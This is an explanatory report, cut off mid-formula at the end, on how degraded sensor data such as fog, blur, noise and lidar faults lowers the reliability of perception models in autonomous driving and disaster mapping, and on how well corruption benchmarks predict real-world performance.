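Waiting for more data is worthwhile as long as the expected benefit of a more accurate answer exceeds the harm from the delay. That benefit usually shrinks with each additional piece of data. Tanaka and colleagues let a detector merge several lidar scans, which makes the point cloud denser but increases processing time.

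| Scans merged | Latency | mAP, ignoring latency | mAP, counting latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 ms | 46.7 | 45.5 |
| 3 | 44 ms | 52.5 | 50.3 |
| 6 | 67 ms | 55.4 | 48.3 |
| 9 | 99 ms | 56.3 | 43.7 |

Using three scans instead of one improved results enough to justify the extra 13 milliseconds. With more than three, the ordinary score still rose, but the added delay outweighed the benefit of the additional points. The best number of scans would probably be higher on a faster computer.

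How dangerous a delay is in driving depends mostly on the distance to the object ahead. A car at 100 km/h needs about 55 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 metres per second squared. If it detects something 90 metres ahead that may be a tyre or a plastic bag, it has 35 metres to spare, or about 1.3 seconds. Waiting for a few more images is sensible in that time, because braking hard for a plastic bag is dangerous too. Once the 35 metres are gone, the danger rises abruptly, and a car that starts to brake 100 milliseconds too late reaches the object at about 22 km/h. Waiting doesn't help at any distance if the next images will be no better, for example because there is mud on the lens.

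In disaster response, the harm from waiting depends more on how people will use the result. If a damage map is meant to guide repairs over the coming weeks, waiting a day for a full-resolution image does less harm than sending crews to the wrong streets. The wait is not worth it when people may be trapped under rubble, when the flood will drain before the clouds clear, or when an emergency manager has to send out crews at seven in the morning with or without the map.

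A system can sometimes avoid this choice by giving a provisional answer and correcting it later. This works best when acting on a wrong answer does little harm. In Google's survey, 79% of the people who received an earthquake alert but felt no shaking still found it very helpful. People who answer such surveys may be unusually patient, but taking cover unnecessarily takes only a few seconds, so an early alert based on thin evidence is often the better choice. Similarly, a car can ease off the accelerator while it collects more images. Evacuating a hospital because of a provisional flood map is much harder to undo.

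## Why do models make more errors on degraded data?

Degradation causes errors in two ways. It can remove information the model needs, in which case no model can reliably find the right answer from that input alone. It can also leave that information in the data but change the data enough that the model applies rules it learned on clean data that no longer fit.

Let *x* be the clean input, *y* the right answer, and *x′* the input that the model receives. Degradation is a random process that turns *x* into *x′*. The same street yields a different image each time, depending on where the raindrops land and how many photons reach the camera. *Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration* (Eastwood, Mason et al., 2021) uses the term *measurement shift* for cases in which only the measuring system has changed and restoring the old features is enough to solve the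 task.

Let *E* be a model's expected error on clean inputs and *E′* its expected error in use, averaged over all scenes and all the ways in which the degradation can turn out. Let *B* and *B′* be the lowest errors that any model could reach on *x* and on *x′*. Then

E′ − E = (B′ − B) + [(E′ − B′) − (E − B)]

The term B′ − B is the lost information. The term in square brackets is the mismatch, which is the increase in errors that a better model could have avoided.

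Lost information can never be negative. No model can do better on degraded inputs than the best possible model does on clean ones, because degrading clean inputs and then applying a model is itself a way of classifying clean inputs. *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2025) proves this for two classes, and the proof also shows that no later sharpening or noise removal can lower *B′*, the lowest error possible on the degraded inputs. Such processing can still help an actual model, either by making the input more like the training data or because a model trained on limited examples falls short of the best possible one.

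### A threshold between two classes

Suppose a model uses a single sensor reading to classify a road as empty or as having a pedestrian on it, and both cases are equally likely. On clean data, the readings follow bell curves centred on −1 for an empty road and +1 for a pedestrian, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The best rule is a threshold at 0. It misclassifies the 2.3% of readings that fall more than two standard deviations from their centre towards the other class.

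Now noise doubles the standard deviation to 1, and every reading also shifts up by 1, much as fog brightens an image. The centres are then 0 and 2. Half of the empty-road readings lie above the old threshold and 2.3% of the pedestrian readings lie below it, so the error is 26.1%. Moving the threshold to 1 reduces the error to 15.9%, the lowest any rule can achieve. Of the total rise in error, 13.6 percentage points come from lost information and about 10.3 from mismatch.

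| Change to the readings | Error with the old threshold | Lowest possible error | Lost information (points) | Mismatch (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 2.3% | 0 | 0 |
| Noise only | 15.9% | 15.9% | 13.6 | 0 |
| Shift only | 25.0% | 2.3% | 0 | 22.7 |
| Noise and shift | 26.1% | 15.9% | 13.6 | 10.3 |

The same shift raises the error rate by 22.7 percentage points on its own but by only 10.3 when there is also noise, because a noisy sensor makes many errors even with the right threshold. A developer who removed the noise but not the shift would lower the error rate only from 26.1% to 25.0%, and could easily but wrongly conclude that the noise hardly mattered.

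The direction of the shift also affects which errors the model makes. The upward shift here mostly produces false alarms. A downward shift of the same size would give the same 26.1% error rate, but the model would miss half of all pedestrians.

Researchers often classify image degradation as *covariate shift*. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (Schneider, Rusak and colleagues, 2020) defines this as a change in how often inputs occur, while the probability of each answer given the input stays the same. The example breaks this condition, because a reading of 0.5 indicates a pedestrian with 98% probability in clean data but only 27% in degraded data. The term fits real images somewhat better, because a foggy image is rarely identical to a clean one. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) applies the term only where the right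 answer can still be recovered.

### How much of a real loss is mismatch?

Nobody knows *B′* for real images, but it can be estimated by training a second model on labelled degraded data. Eastwood and colleagues did this with a small network that sorts handwritten characters into 47 classes. It correctly classified 89.4% of clean characters but only 29.5% of altered ones, such as blurred or recoloured characters. Training on labelled altered characters raised accuracy on them to 86.8%, so roughly 57 of the 60 lost percentage points were due to mismatch. For the most harmful alterations, accuracy rose from 3.8% to 85.7%, so even accuracy close to guessing doesn't prove that the information is gone.

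The retrained model only approximates the best possible model. On two datasets of small photographs of objects, the researchers' method, which adapts a model without any labels, beat retraining with labels. Estimates of this kind therefore tend to attribute some avoidable errors to lost information.

Fog gives a similar result, at least in simulation. In *FogDrive*, a detector trained on clear images lost 19–61% of its mAP on foggy ones, while detectors trained on each level of fog matched the clear-weather score. That would mean nearly all of the loss came from the mismatch between training and test images. However, *FogDrive* attributes the equal scores to the geometry of its annotations, and training on real fog would probably help less at long range, where fog can erase contrast altogether.

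### Inside the network

The early layers of an image network respond to small patterns such as edges, and later layers combine these responses to detect parts such as wheels and windows, and finally to assign a class. Eastwood and colleagues studied a first-layer filter that responded to horizontal edges in images of white characters on black. When the characters were pink on green, the filter responded to similar arrangements of light and dark, but these were no longer horizontal edges. The later layers processed its output as if it still indicated horizontal edges. For many of the image alterations they tested, adapting only the first two blocks of layers was enough to restore performance.

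Blur and coarse resolution remove fine surface detail first, so they do most harm to a model that depends on it. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues combined the outline of one object with the surface of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair. People mostly named the object that supplied the outline, while networks mostly named the one that supplied the texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that the added texture also contained bits of outline and covered the background. They instead removed one kind of cue at a time. With fine texture smoothed away, people kept 98% of their original accuracy and a standard network, ResNet-50, kept 80%. Since people did so well, most of the information must still have been in the pictures, so most of the network's loss came from the mismatch between the smoothed pictures and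 those it was trained on.

The same network lost far more accuracy, keeping only 28% of it, when the researchers cut the pictures into small squares and shuffled them, which destroys local shape. Texture therefore seems to be a secondary cause for everyday photographs. It mattered much more in aerial and satellite images, where smoothing substantially reduced accuracy on all five datasets tested. Those datasets contain land-use classes such as fields and housing, not damaged roofs, but a damage model probably depends on texture too. That would help explain why shrinking the Dekle Beach image changed so many labels.

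Many networks use *batch normalisation*, which subtracts an average from each value at certain layers and divides by a standard deviation, so that the next layer receives values in a similar range. Both figures come from the training data and stay fixed afterwards. If fog raises the values, subtracting the old average no longer centres them.

Schneider and colleagues tested the effect of outdated normalization statistics on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with 15 kinds of corruption at five severities. They kept the weights of a ResNet-50 unchanged and replaced only the statistics stored from training with ones computed from the corrupted images, without labels. Accuracy rose from 39.2% to 50.7%. The network scores about 76% on clean images, so outdated statistics accounted for roughly a third of the lost accuracy.

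This cause doesn't apply to every model. The gain disappeared in networks pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures. For the most harmful alterations of the handwritten characters, new statistics didn't help (3.7% with them, 3.8% without), but retraining did.

**Features that worked only in clean data.** A network can also learn faint, fine-grained patterns that correlate with a class in the training images but that a person would never use. *AugMix* (2019) tested this by adding one regular wave pattern at a time to small photographs in ten classes. Broad waves did little harm, but with fine ones an ordinary network's error exceeded 80%, compared with 90% for random guessing. A fixed pattern removes almost no information, since anyone who knew it could subtract it, so nearly all the errors came from the mismatch between training and test images.

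Training on noisy images makes a network rely less on fine patterns and more on coarse brightness differences. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) found that this training improved performance on fine-grained corruptions but worsened it on broad ones such as low contrast and fog, which weakens those coarse differences.

### Confident and wrong

Ideally, a model would become less confident as its input gets worse. A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The usual measure, expected calibration error, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. A perfectly calibrated model has an error of zero.

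In the two-class example, confidence stays high because the model's formula computes it from a reading's distance to the threshold, and the degradation pushes many readings far from the threshold. On clean readings, the formula is correct, and average confidence equals accuracy at 97.7%. After the noise and the shift, average confidence is still about 96%, but accuracy falls to 74%. At a reading of exactly 1, the model is more than 99.9% confident that the reading comes from a pedestrian, although the true odds are even. Noise alone would lower accuracy to 84% and also leave confidence at about 96%, so a model can be overconfident even when its threshold is still the best one.

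Most classifiers are further limited because they divide 100% of the probability among the classes they know, leaving none for "too dark to tell". *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch et al., 2024) points out that this assumes a closed world, in which every input belongs to a known class.

Recent measurements mostly agree with the example. Lehmann and colleagues added artificial cloud to satellite and aerial images and tested 16 models. Average accuracy fell from 84% to 34% under medium cloud and 15% under the heaviest, and almost every model became more overconfident as the cloud thickened. Two standard remedies, using clean data to rescale the models' confidence and averaging several models, could not counteract the overconfidence. Models pretrained on satellite images became more overconfident than those pretrained on everyday photographs. This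 may be because their internal representations changed less under cloud, but the evidence is only a correlation.

Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, found an extreme case in Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that answers questions about images. In severe low light, its accuracy on 100 food photographs with four possible answers fell from 99% to 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. The confidence it stated in words stayed near 87%. Its internal probabilities had separated right from wrong answers well under milder degradation, but in severe low light they fell by only about 6 points.

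But overconfidence is not inevitable. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared older and newer image classifiers on ImageNet-C. The older ones became extremely overconfident. Three newer ones were underconfident on clean images, so corruption brought their accuracy down closer to their confidence. This is partly luck, because the initial underconfidence offset the drop in accuracy. Correcting the confidence of EVA, one of the newer models, on clean images made its calibration worse under the two most severe levels of corruption.

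Driving detectors can be badly calibrated even in good weather. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) reports a calibration error of 0.44 in clear conditions and 0.58 at night for the detector DETR, and 0.20 in clear weather and 0.28 in rain for Faster R-CNN. These figures cover only the boxes that the detectors output. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) concludes from earlier work that changed conditions hurt detectors mainly by making them miss objects. A missed pedestrian has no box and therefore no confidence score, which seriously limits any monitor that relies on confidence.

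### From the detector to the brakes

A detection error matters only if it changes what the car does. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of an unfamiliar road sign that requires cars to stop. The error is harmless if the detector mistakes the sign for another that requires stopping, but if the detector misses it, the car may drive on.

Between detection and planning, most systems have a tracker, which links the boxes from successive frames and estimates each object's speed. Small position errors can become large speed errors at this step. Suppose a car is waiting to turn left while another approaches at 50 km/h. Half a second ago the other car was 67 metres away, and now it is 60. If the detector places it at 62 metres, it appears to have covered 5 metres instead of 7, so the tracker estimates its speed at 36 km/h. The planner then calculates that it will arrive in 6.2 seconds, but it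 will arrive in 4.3. *The missing link* (2021), a safety analysis, describes this hazard and names precipitation as a possible cause of such a run of errors.

A position error that grows over several frames distorts the tracker's estimate of speed. A constant error of 2 metres would cancel out when the tracker calculates speed, and a tracker that uses many frames averages out random errors.

Tracking can also compensate for detection errors. When the detector misses a cyclist in one frame, the tracker can predict her position from her last speed, so the planner can still account for her. *Failing to Learn* (2017) used tracks with no matching detection box to find objects that a detector had missed.

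A tracker can predict where an object is when the detector misses it, but the prediction becomes less reliable as the gap between detections grows. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a car following another. The share of runs without a collision rose with the share of frames in which the detector found the car ahead, but only up to about 75%. The length of the gaps had a much larger effect. At 10 frames per second, a detector that misses every fourth frame leaves gaps of a tenth of a second. If it misses the same share in one block, two seconds out of every eight, a car at 50 km/h drives 28 metres relying on predictions. Fog and mud last for many frames, so degraded data tends to produce the long gaps that a tracker handles worst.

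The planner can also correct some errors, because it replans many times a second. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that tests without a planner cannot show which errors it would have corrected. Telling the planner how uncertain each detection is helps too. In *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026) compared two driving pipelines in simulation, and the one that gave the planner more of this uncertainty information handled complex scenarios better. An overconfident detector would presumably undo much of that benefit, because it would report wrong classes to the planner as nearly certain.

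The drone survey has no tracker, but it averages over the pixels of each building, so a few misclassified pixels rarely change the building's label. A shadow over half the roof can change it, because the errors it causes are all in the same direction and don't cancel out in the average.

### One reading or several

Researchers rarely know what share of the information real sensors lose in degraded conditions. Measuring the loss in fog, for example, would require recordings of the same street with the same traffic in both fog and clear air, and enough labelled foggy recordings to train a nearly perfect model. Artificially corrupted images each have a clean version for comparison, but the corruptions only approximate real degradation.

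The split also depends on what counts as the input. In the two-class example, degradation raises the lowest possible error by 13.6 points if the model has a single reading. Averaging four readings of the same spot with independent errors cuts the standard deviation from 1 back to 0.5 and returns the lowest possible error to 2.3%. With the old threshold, however, the error would still be 25.0%, because averaging does not remove the shift. Averaging also does not help if all four readings have the same error, as with four frames taken through the same patch of mud. In that case the car needs a second camera or a radar.

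Information may also be missing only temporarily but still arrive too late to use. The first satellite image of Mandalay was too cloudy for any model to map the damage, and the usable image came too late for anyone who had to send out a rescue team that morning.

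## How much reliability is lost, and how well do tests predict it?

Cars rarely record the same traffic in both clear air and fog, so researchers mostly test robustness by corrupting clean images with software and comparing a model's scores before and after. The original labels remain valid because the corruption doesn't change which objects are in the image, and the software can repeat each corruption at several set severities.

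### The ImageNet-C recipe

Most such tests follow *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), which introduced ImageNet-C. This dataset applies 15 corruptions, at five severities each, to test photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, giving 75 corrupted versions of every photograph. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather, and digital faults such as JPEG compression. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these corruptions, because the test should measure how a model copes with degradation that is new to it.

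Some corruptions are harder than others, so they compare each model with AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The corruption error for one corruption, such as fog, is

CE = 100 × (E1 + E2 + E3 + E4 + E5) / (A1 + A2 + A3 + A4 + A5)

where E1 to E5 are the model's error rates at the five severities and A1 to A5 are AlexNet's. Suppose a model gets 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70% of the foggy images wrong, which adds up to 250, and AlexNet gets 60, 70, 80, 92 and 98% wrong, which adds up to 400. The model's corruption error for fog is then 62.5. Its overall score is the mean over the 15 corruptions. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

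ResNet-50, the network used in several experiments in the previous section, had a corruption score of 76.7. But it made far fewer errors than AlexNet on clean images (23.9% against 43.5%), so Hendrycks and Dietterich calculated a second version of the score, which first subtracts each model's clean error. By that measure, models barely improved from AlexNet to the ResNets, and may have become slightly worse. Clean accuracy also didn't reliably predict how models ranked by corruption score. VGG-19 made fewer errors than ResNet-18 on clean images (27.6% against 30.2%) but had a worse corruption score (88.9 against 84.7).

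Newer models lose far less. *DINOv3* (2025) reports a score of 19.6 for an image model with 7 billion parameters, which is less than a third of either ResNet-50's score of 76.7 or its plain error rate of about 61%. Part of the gain probably comes from training on huge image collections that include many dark, blurred and compressed pictures, so the corruptions are less new to these models. Models still rank differently on clean and corrupted images. SigLIP 2 is slightly more accurate than DINOv3 on clean photographs, 89.1% to 88.4%, but does worse on corrupted ones, with a score of 30.0 against DINOv3's 19.6.

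### Corrupting cameras and lidar

In 2023, researchers built similar tests for detectors that locate objects in 3D by corrupting two established driving datasets. KITTI-C has 20 corruptions, including snow, camera noise and missing lidar points, at five severities. nuScenes-C has a similar design, and Robo3D focuses on lidar. MultiCorrupt, released in 2024, has ten kinds of degradation for detectors that use both cameras and lidar. *Repair Before You Fuse* (Thai, Ly and colleagues, 2026) reports that MultiCorrupt showed that robustness depends strongly on how a detector combines their data.

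Thai and colleagues also reran some older detectors. One of them, Focals Conv-F, had an average precision of 85.9 out of 100 for cars on clean KITTI data and 73.7 over all 20 corruptions, a loss of about 14%. Its average precision fell by less than 10 points under each of 16 corruptions, but by between 41 and 58 points under the other four (snow, rain, fog and fast-moving objects).

RoboFusion-L, which draws on a large pretrained image model, has a published score of 85.3 in KITTI-C's artificial snow, compared with 34.6 for the older Focals Conv-F. The snow therefore can't have removed the information needed to find most of the cars, so most of Focals Conv-F's loss must come from mismatch, as defined in the previous section.

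On nuScenes-C, the most harmful corruption differs from one detector to the next. The table shows mAP out of 100.

| Condition | BEVFusion | DeepInteraction | MoME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 68.5 | 69.9 | 71.2 |
| Snow | 62.8 | 62.4 | 64.0 |
| Fog | 54.1 | 54.8 | 68.5 |
| Lidar with a narrowed view | 27.2 | 42.7 | 51.9 |
| Errors in correcting for the car's own movement | 27.6 | 40.0 | 41.8 |
| Crosstalk between lidars | 67.3 | 68.1 | 10.8 |

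Crosstalk, in which a lidar picks up another lidar's pulses, hardly affects two of the detectors and almost disables the third. The figures for BEVFusion and DeepInteraction are averages over five severity levels, while MoME's are for the second level only. Small differences between the columns therefore mean little, but a fairly mild setting can't explain a drop to 10.8.

The effect of a complete sensor failure can vary just as much, depending on which sensor fails. In a related test, TransFusion, which uses both cameras and lidar, fell from 66.9 to 0 without lidar data, but only to 61.6 with camera views missing.

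### Blur, dim light or compression?

*GWMDriveVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extensive recent driving results. It tested planners that turn camera images directly into a path for the car. Most of them are *vision-language-action models*, which build on models trained on images and text. The main test, NAVSIM, uses 12,146 recorded moments. A simulator follows each planned path for four seconds while the other road users move as they did in the recording. The score, from 0 to 100, multiplies a safety term by a term for progress, distance from danger and comfort. The safety term is zero if the car causes a collision or leaves the drivable area.

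The next table gives the points that three of these models lost.

| Model | Clean score | Blur | Half brightness | Motion blur | JPEG | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 90.7 | 3.4 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 5.3 | 9.1 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 2.5 |
| Qwen-Drive | 90.5 | 2.3 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 0.8 |

Blur harmed the first model most, dim light the second, and compression the third. The ranking of models in one condition also poorly predicts their ranking in another. Fu and colleagues compared eleven models in pairs, and in 17 of the 55 pairs, the model that was better on clean images was worse on images with artificial snow.

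An average loss of 2 or 3 points can include serious failures, because the average doesn't show how the loss is distributed. ReCogDrive-2B's 3.4-point loss under blur could mean that every path got slightly worse, or that about one path in 27 went from a typical score to zero because the car now hits something.

Small differences between published scores can also come from the scoring method. Some researchers let a model propose several paths and report the best one, chosen using the right answer, which a car doesn't have while driving. Fu and colleagues found that picking the best of six paths this way adds 0.9 to 1.3 points, more than the 0.83 points that separate the five best earlier models.

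DRIVE-C, Aher's set of corrupted driving videos, can't yet show which degradation does the most harm. Its 600 corrupted clips come from ten clean ones of about four seconds each, recorded on two days in Michigan. Every corrupted frame lines up exactly with its clean original, so it is easy to compare a model's output on the two. But the clips have no labelled objects, and Aher reports no detector scores. Each clip's "sensor health" value comes from a formula based on the type and severity of the corruption, so it falls as severity rises, regardless of the effect on a detector.

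### Right answers to a black image

A model can also keep its score because it never depended much on the image. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* with *DriveBench*, a set of 20,498 questions and answers about street scenes. They put the questions to 12 vision-language models, which give text answers to questions about images, and showed them clean images, images with one of 15 corruptions, or completely black ones.

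Most of the models answered about as well with corrupted images as with clean ones, but the test with black images suggested that this was not robustness. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions about how a road user is moving, where random guessing would give the right answer about 33% of the time.

| Model | Clean images | Black images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
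| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL (72B) | 60.0% | 23.5% |

This is possible because the questions give the camera and the object's position in the image. An object near the middle of the rear camera's view is probably a car driving behind, so "going ahead" is a good guess. Similarly, in the dataset from which Xie and colleagues took their questions, "go straight" was the right answer to 78.6% of questions about the car's own next move. They rebalanced the answers for DriveBench, but the position clues remained.

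The rebalancing may also have been incomplete. LLaVA-1.5 answered "going ahead" whatever the corruption. If it gave that answer to every question in the table, a fixed answer was right half the time, and GPT-4o scored only nine points higher. Xie and colleagues also preferred questions that GPT-4o could answer correctly, which may have favoured questions with strong clues in the text.

Corruption lowered people's score at predicting the car's behaviour from 69.5 to 54.1, but GPT-4o's only from 45.4 to 44.3. GPT-4o's answers to open questions, which another language model graded, kept about 95% of their score when it was given no image. Such answers, for example "keep a safe distance and watch for pedestrians", are sensible on almost any street.

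The result applies less to LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2-VL (72B), which clearly used the images for the questions in the table, since their accuracy fell to about the level of guessing or lower without them. When a question mentioned the corruption, many models became less accurate, and some replied that they could not tell from such an image. That reply lowers a model's score, but it would often be the better answer in a car.

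All 12 models are from 2024 or earlier, and it is unclear whether the much stronger models released since then still answer from the text. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) still relies on DriveBench for this finding and notes that there is less research on more varied tasks. *The RoboSense Challenge* (2026) includes driving questions with corrupted images because most evaluations still use clean ones.

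In newer work on models that plan a path, Fu and colleagues replaced every camera image with plain grey and measured how many points each model lost. An early training stage of NoRD, one of their models, lost little from corruption partly because it made little use of the camera. A planner can make little use of the camera even without a question's text to draw on, because it usually also receives the car's speed, and continuing as before is right most of the time. Further training with rewards for good driving increased the models' dependence on the camera in all seven cases compared.

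### A smaller drop from a worse model

Many benchmarks report relative loss, which is the share of a model's clean score that it loses under corruption. Comparing models by this number alone can lead to choosing the wrong one, as in this invented example with mAP scores.

| Condition | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Blur | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Fog | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Night | 0.60 | 0.51 |
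| Average of the three corruptions | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Relative loss | 20% | 10% |

Model B's relative loss is half of model A's, but A performs better in every row, so A is the better choice for a car. Thai and colleagues point out that a lower clean score can by itself reduce the relative loss, so the two figures should be read together.

A real model can also lose less to corruption than another model and still score lower. The early version of NoRD lost 0.7 points on average over the five corruptions, and ReCogDrive-2B lost 2.0. But NoRD started at 76.6 and ReCogDrive-2B at 90.7, and ReCogDrive-2B's lowest score under the five corruptions was more than ten points above NoRD's highest.

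The relative loss shows how far a model's score on clean data overstates its performance in bad conditions, but someone choosing a model needs the scores themselves for each condition.

### Artificial snow and real fog

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, compared artificial with real degradation. They tested models that had been trained on clear street scenes to assign a class such as "road" or "person" to every pixel. The test images were artificially corrupted street scenes and real photographs from ACDC, a dataset recorded in fog, rain, snow and at night. They then calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that the artificial test perfectly predicts the differences between models on real images, and 0 would mean that it doesn't predict them at all.

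| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. One likely reason is that the artificial fog in these tests is a random pattern laid over the image without regard to distance, while real fog hides distant objects much more than near ones. The weak result for night is unsurprising because the standard brightness corruption makes images lighter.

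The overall correlation that Agnihotri and colleagues found supports using artificial corruptions for a first comparison of models, but it doesn't support their conclusion that these corruptions are a reliable substitute for photographs taken in bad weather. They correlated scores rather than losses, and a generally better model tends to score higher on both sets of images, even if the corruption resembles nothing on a real road. A correlation also doesn't show how large the loss is. If every model lost twice as much in real snow as in artificial snow, the two sets of scores could still agree closely. The results therefore don't support using artificial tests to estimate how many pedestrians a car will miss in fog.

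Simulators have a similar problem even in clear weather. Steinhauser and colleagues also compared the real street images from their compression test with computer-generated copies of the same scenes. A detector's output differed between the original and the copy, even without added degradation. A simulated fog test therefore measures the effect of fog on rendered images, which may differ from its effect on camera images.

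### Severities, weights and combinations

A claim that blur does more harm than dim light is incomplete without the settings. Fu and colleagues compared a 4-pixel-radius blur with halved brightness. A weaker blur or a darker image might have reversed the order, and there is no natural scale for matching the severity of the two. Agnihotri and colleagues used only the third of the five standard severities, because earlier work had found the first too weak and the fifth too strong. Reporting a model's score at every severity is therefore better, and recording how often each severity occurs on the road is better still.

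A robustness score also depends on which corruptions it includes and how it weights them. Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness as average accuracy over corruptions, weighted by how often each occurs in the real world, but their score gives all 15 corruptions equal weight. On KITTI-C, Focals Conv-F loses 14% over all 20 corruptions, but 41% over the four weather conditions (snow, rain, fog and strong sunlight).

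Weighting by frequency also has a drawback, because it can hide poor results in rare conditions. If a car spent 90% of its time in clear air, 6% in rain, 3% in fog and 1% in snow, Focals Conv-F would average about 81.5, close to its clean score of 85.9, and its very poor result in snow would barely lower the average. For safety, a rare condition in which the car misses most other vehicles deserves more weight than its share of driving time.

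No choice of weights is neutral. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lost in Vagueness* that calling a system robust requires specifying which aspect of its performance should stay stable, against which disturbances and in what environment. The European Union's AI Act requires "an appropriate level" of robustness from high-risk systems but sets no metrics or thresholds, so for now the companies that make them decide much of this themselves.

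Most benchmarks apply one corruption at a time, while a winter night can combine darkness, road spray and a dirty lens. Tao and colleagues tested combinations in CARLA, a driving simulator. TransFuser, a planner that uses a camera and lidar, had a driving score of 32.1 out of 100 with a corrupted camera, 36.4 with corrupted lidar and 24.5 with both. The results don't include a score with both sensors clean, so we can't tell whether the combined loss equals the sum of the separate losses.

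The losses from separate corruptions don't necessarily add up when the corruptions occur together. In the two-class example of the previous section, noise and shift together raised the error by much less than the sum of their separate effects. With real sensors, the combined loss can also be larger than the sum, for instance when a lidar that was compensating for a bad camera also fails. Testing each corruption separately can't distinguish these cases.

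### From a score to a decision

Detection scores count errors that don't affect driving. Missing a van in a car park lowers the score as much as missing one in the car's lane. Most of the scores above also ignore how late a result arrives. The position of a defect matters too, since a patch of mud that is harmless over the sky is dangerous if it hides a child. *Hidden Hazards* (2026) uses the usual corruptions but controls where they fall in the image relative to the hazard, which is a sensible improvement on spreading them evenly.

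A *closed-loop* test is more direct. The model controls a simulated car and has to deal with the consequences of its own decisions, whereas an *open-loop* test only compares its output with a recording. The two can give very different results. In the simulations by Tanaka and colleagues, late detections lowered the detection score far more than the driving score, while placing nearby objects too far away did more harm to the driving. A detection benchmark can therefore overstate the effect of late detections on driving and understate the effect of these distance errors.

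Bench2Drive, a widely used closed-loop test, now has a version for degraded conditions. According to *Hidden Hazards*, it covers failed camera streams, errors in the car's estimate of its own state and delayed controls. Closed-loop scores also need checking. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found that Bench2Drive's comfort score mostly measured how long a car stood still, and the two had a correlation of 0.97 across eight models. A car that stopped in the middle of the road because of a dirty camera could therefore score well on comfort.

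None of these tests links a benchmark score to crashes on real roads. Doing so would require driving many kilometres in bad conditions with the same software, and serious crashes are too rare to compare dozens of models this way.

Disaster response allows a somewhat closer comparison, because the drone teams' 2026 rehearsal used real flights over places whose condition was known. In earlier tests, misaligned map lines had only slightly lowered the road-damage models' already poor scores, but in the rehearsal they were the main reason the model marked far too much road as damaged.

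## Can better training, extra sensors or live repair close the gap?

The most direct remedy for a detector that fails on blurred images is to train it on blurred images. This can recover the accuracy lost because the training images differ from those the detector meets in use, which is often most of the loss, but it cannot restore a pedestrian whom the blur has erased from the image.

### Training on blurred photographs

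Etzold and colleagues tried this with YOLO11n, the smallest model in a widely used family of fast detectors. It comes pretrained on everyday photographs, and they trained it further on an older research dataset with six classes: bicycle, bus, car, motorbike, person and train. They first shrank each photograph to 416 pixels on its longer side.

To imitate motion blur, they replaced each pixel with the average of a horizontal strip of pixels centred on it. The strips ranged from 3 pixels wide (0.7% of the image's longer side) to 45 pixels (10.8%). They tested on eight blur strengths in this range but trained only on the five weakest, up to 6.5%. They also varied the share of training images they blurred, from 10% to 100%, and trained a separate model for every combination. They repeated the experiment ten times, each time with a different split of the photographs between training and testing.

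A model trained only on clean images scored an mAP of 0.92 on clean test images, about 0.5 at a blur of 3.6%, and 0.042 at the strongest blur. When 80% of the training images were blurred at the 6.5% level, the score at the strongest blur rose by 0.648 to about 0.69, even though no training image was blurred that strongly. This recovered roughly three quarters of the mAP the first model had lost, so most of the drop must have come from the mismatch between its training and test images.

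For all but the weakest training blur, blurring the first 10% of the training images brought the largest gain, and blurring more of them added moderately to it.

The score on clean images fell only slightly as long as some of the training images stayed clean. For the 80% model, the paper gives the drop as 0.048 in one place and 0.042 in another. The second figure may be a slip, since 0.042 is also the clean-trained model's score at the strongest blur, but either way the clean score stays near 0.87. When Etzold and colleagues blurred every training image at the 6.5% level, the clean score fell by 0.813 to about 0.11, which would make the detector useless on a clear day.

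To sum up a model's robustness in one number, they use

r = 1 − (clean mAP − degraded mAP)

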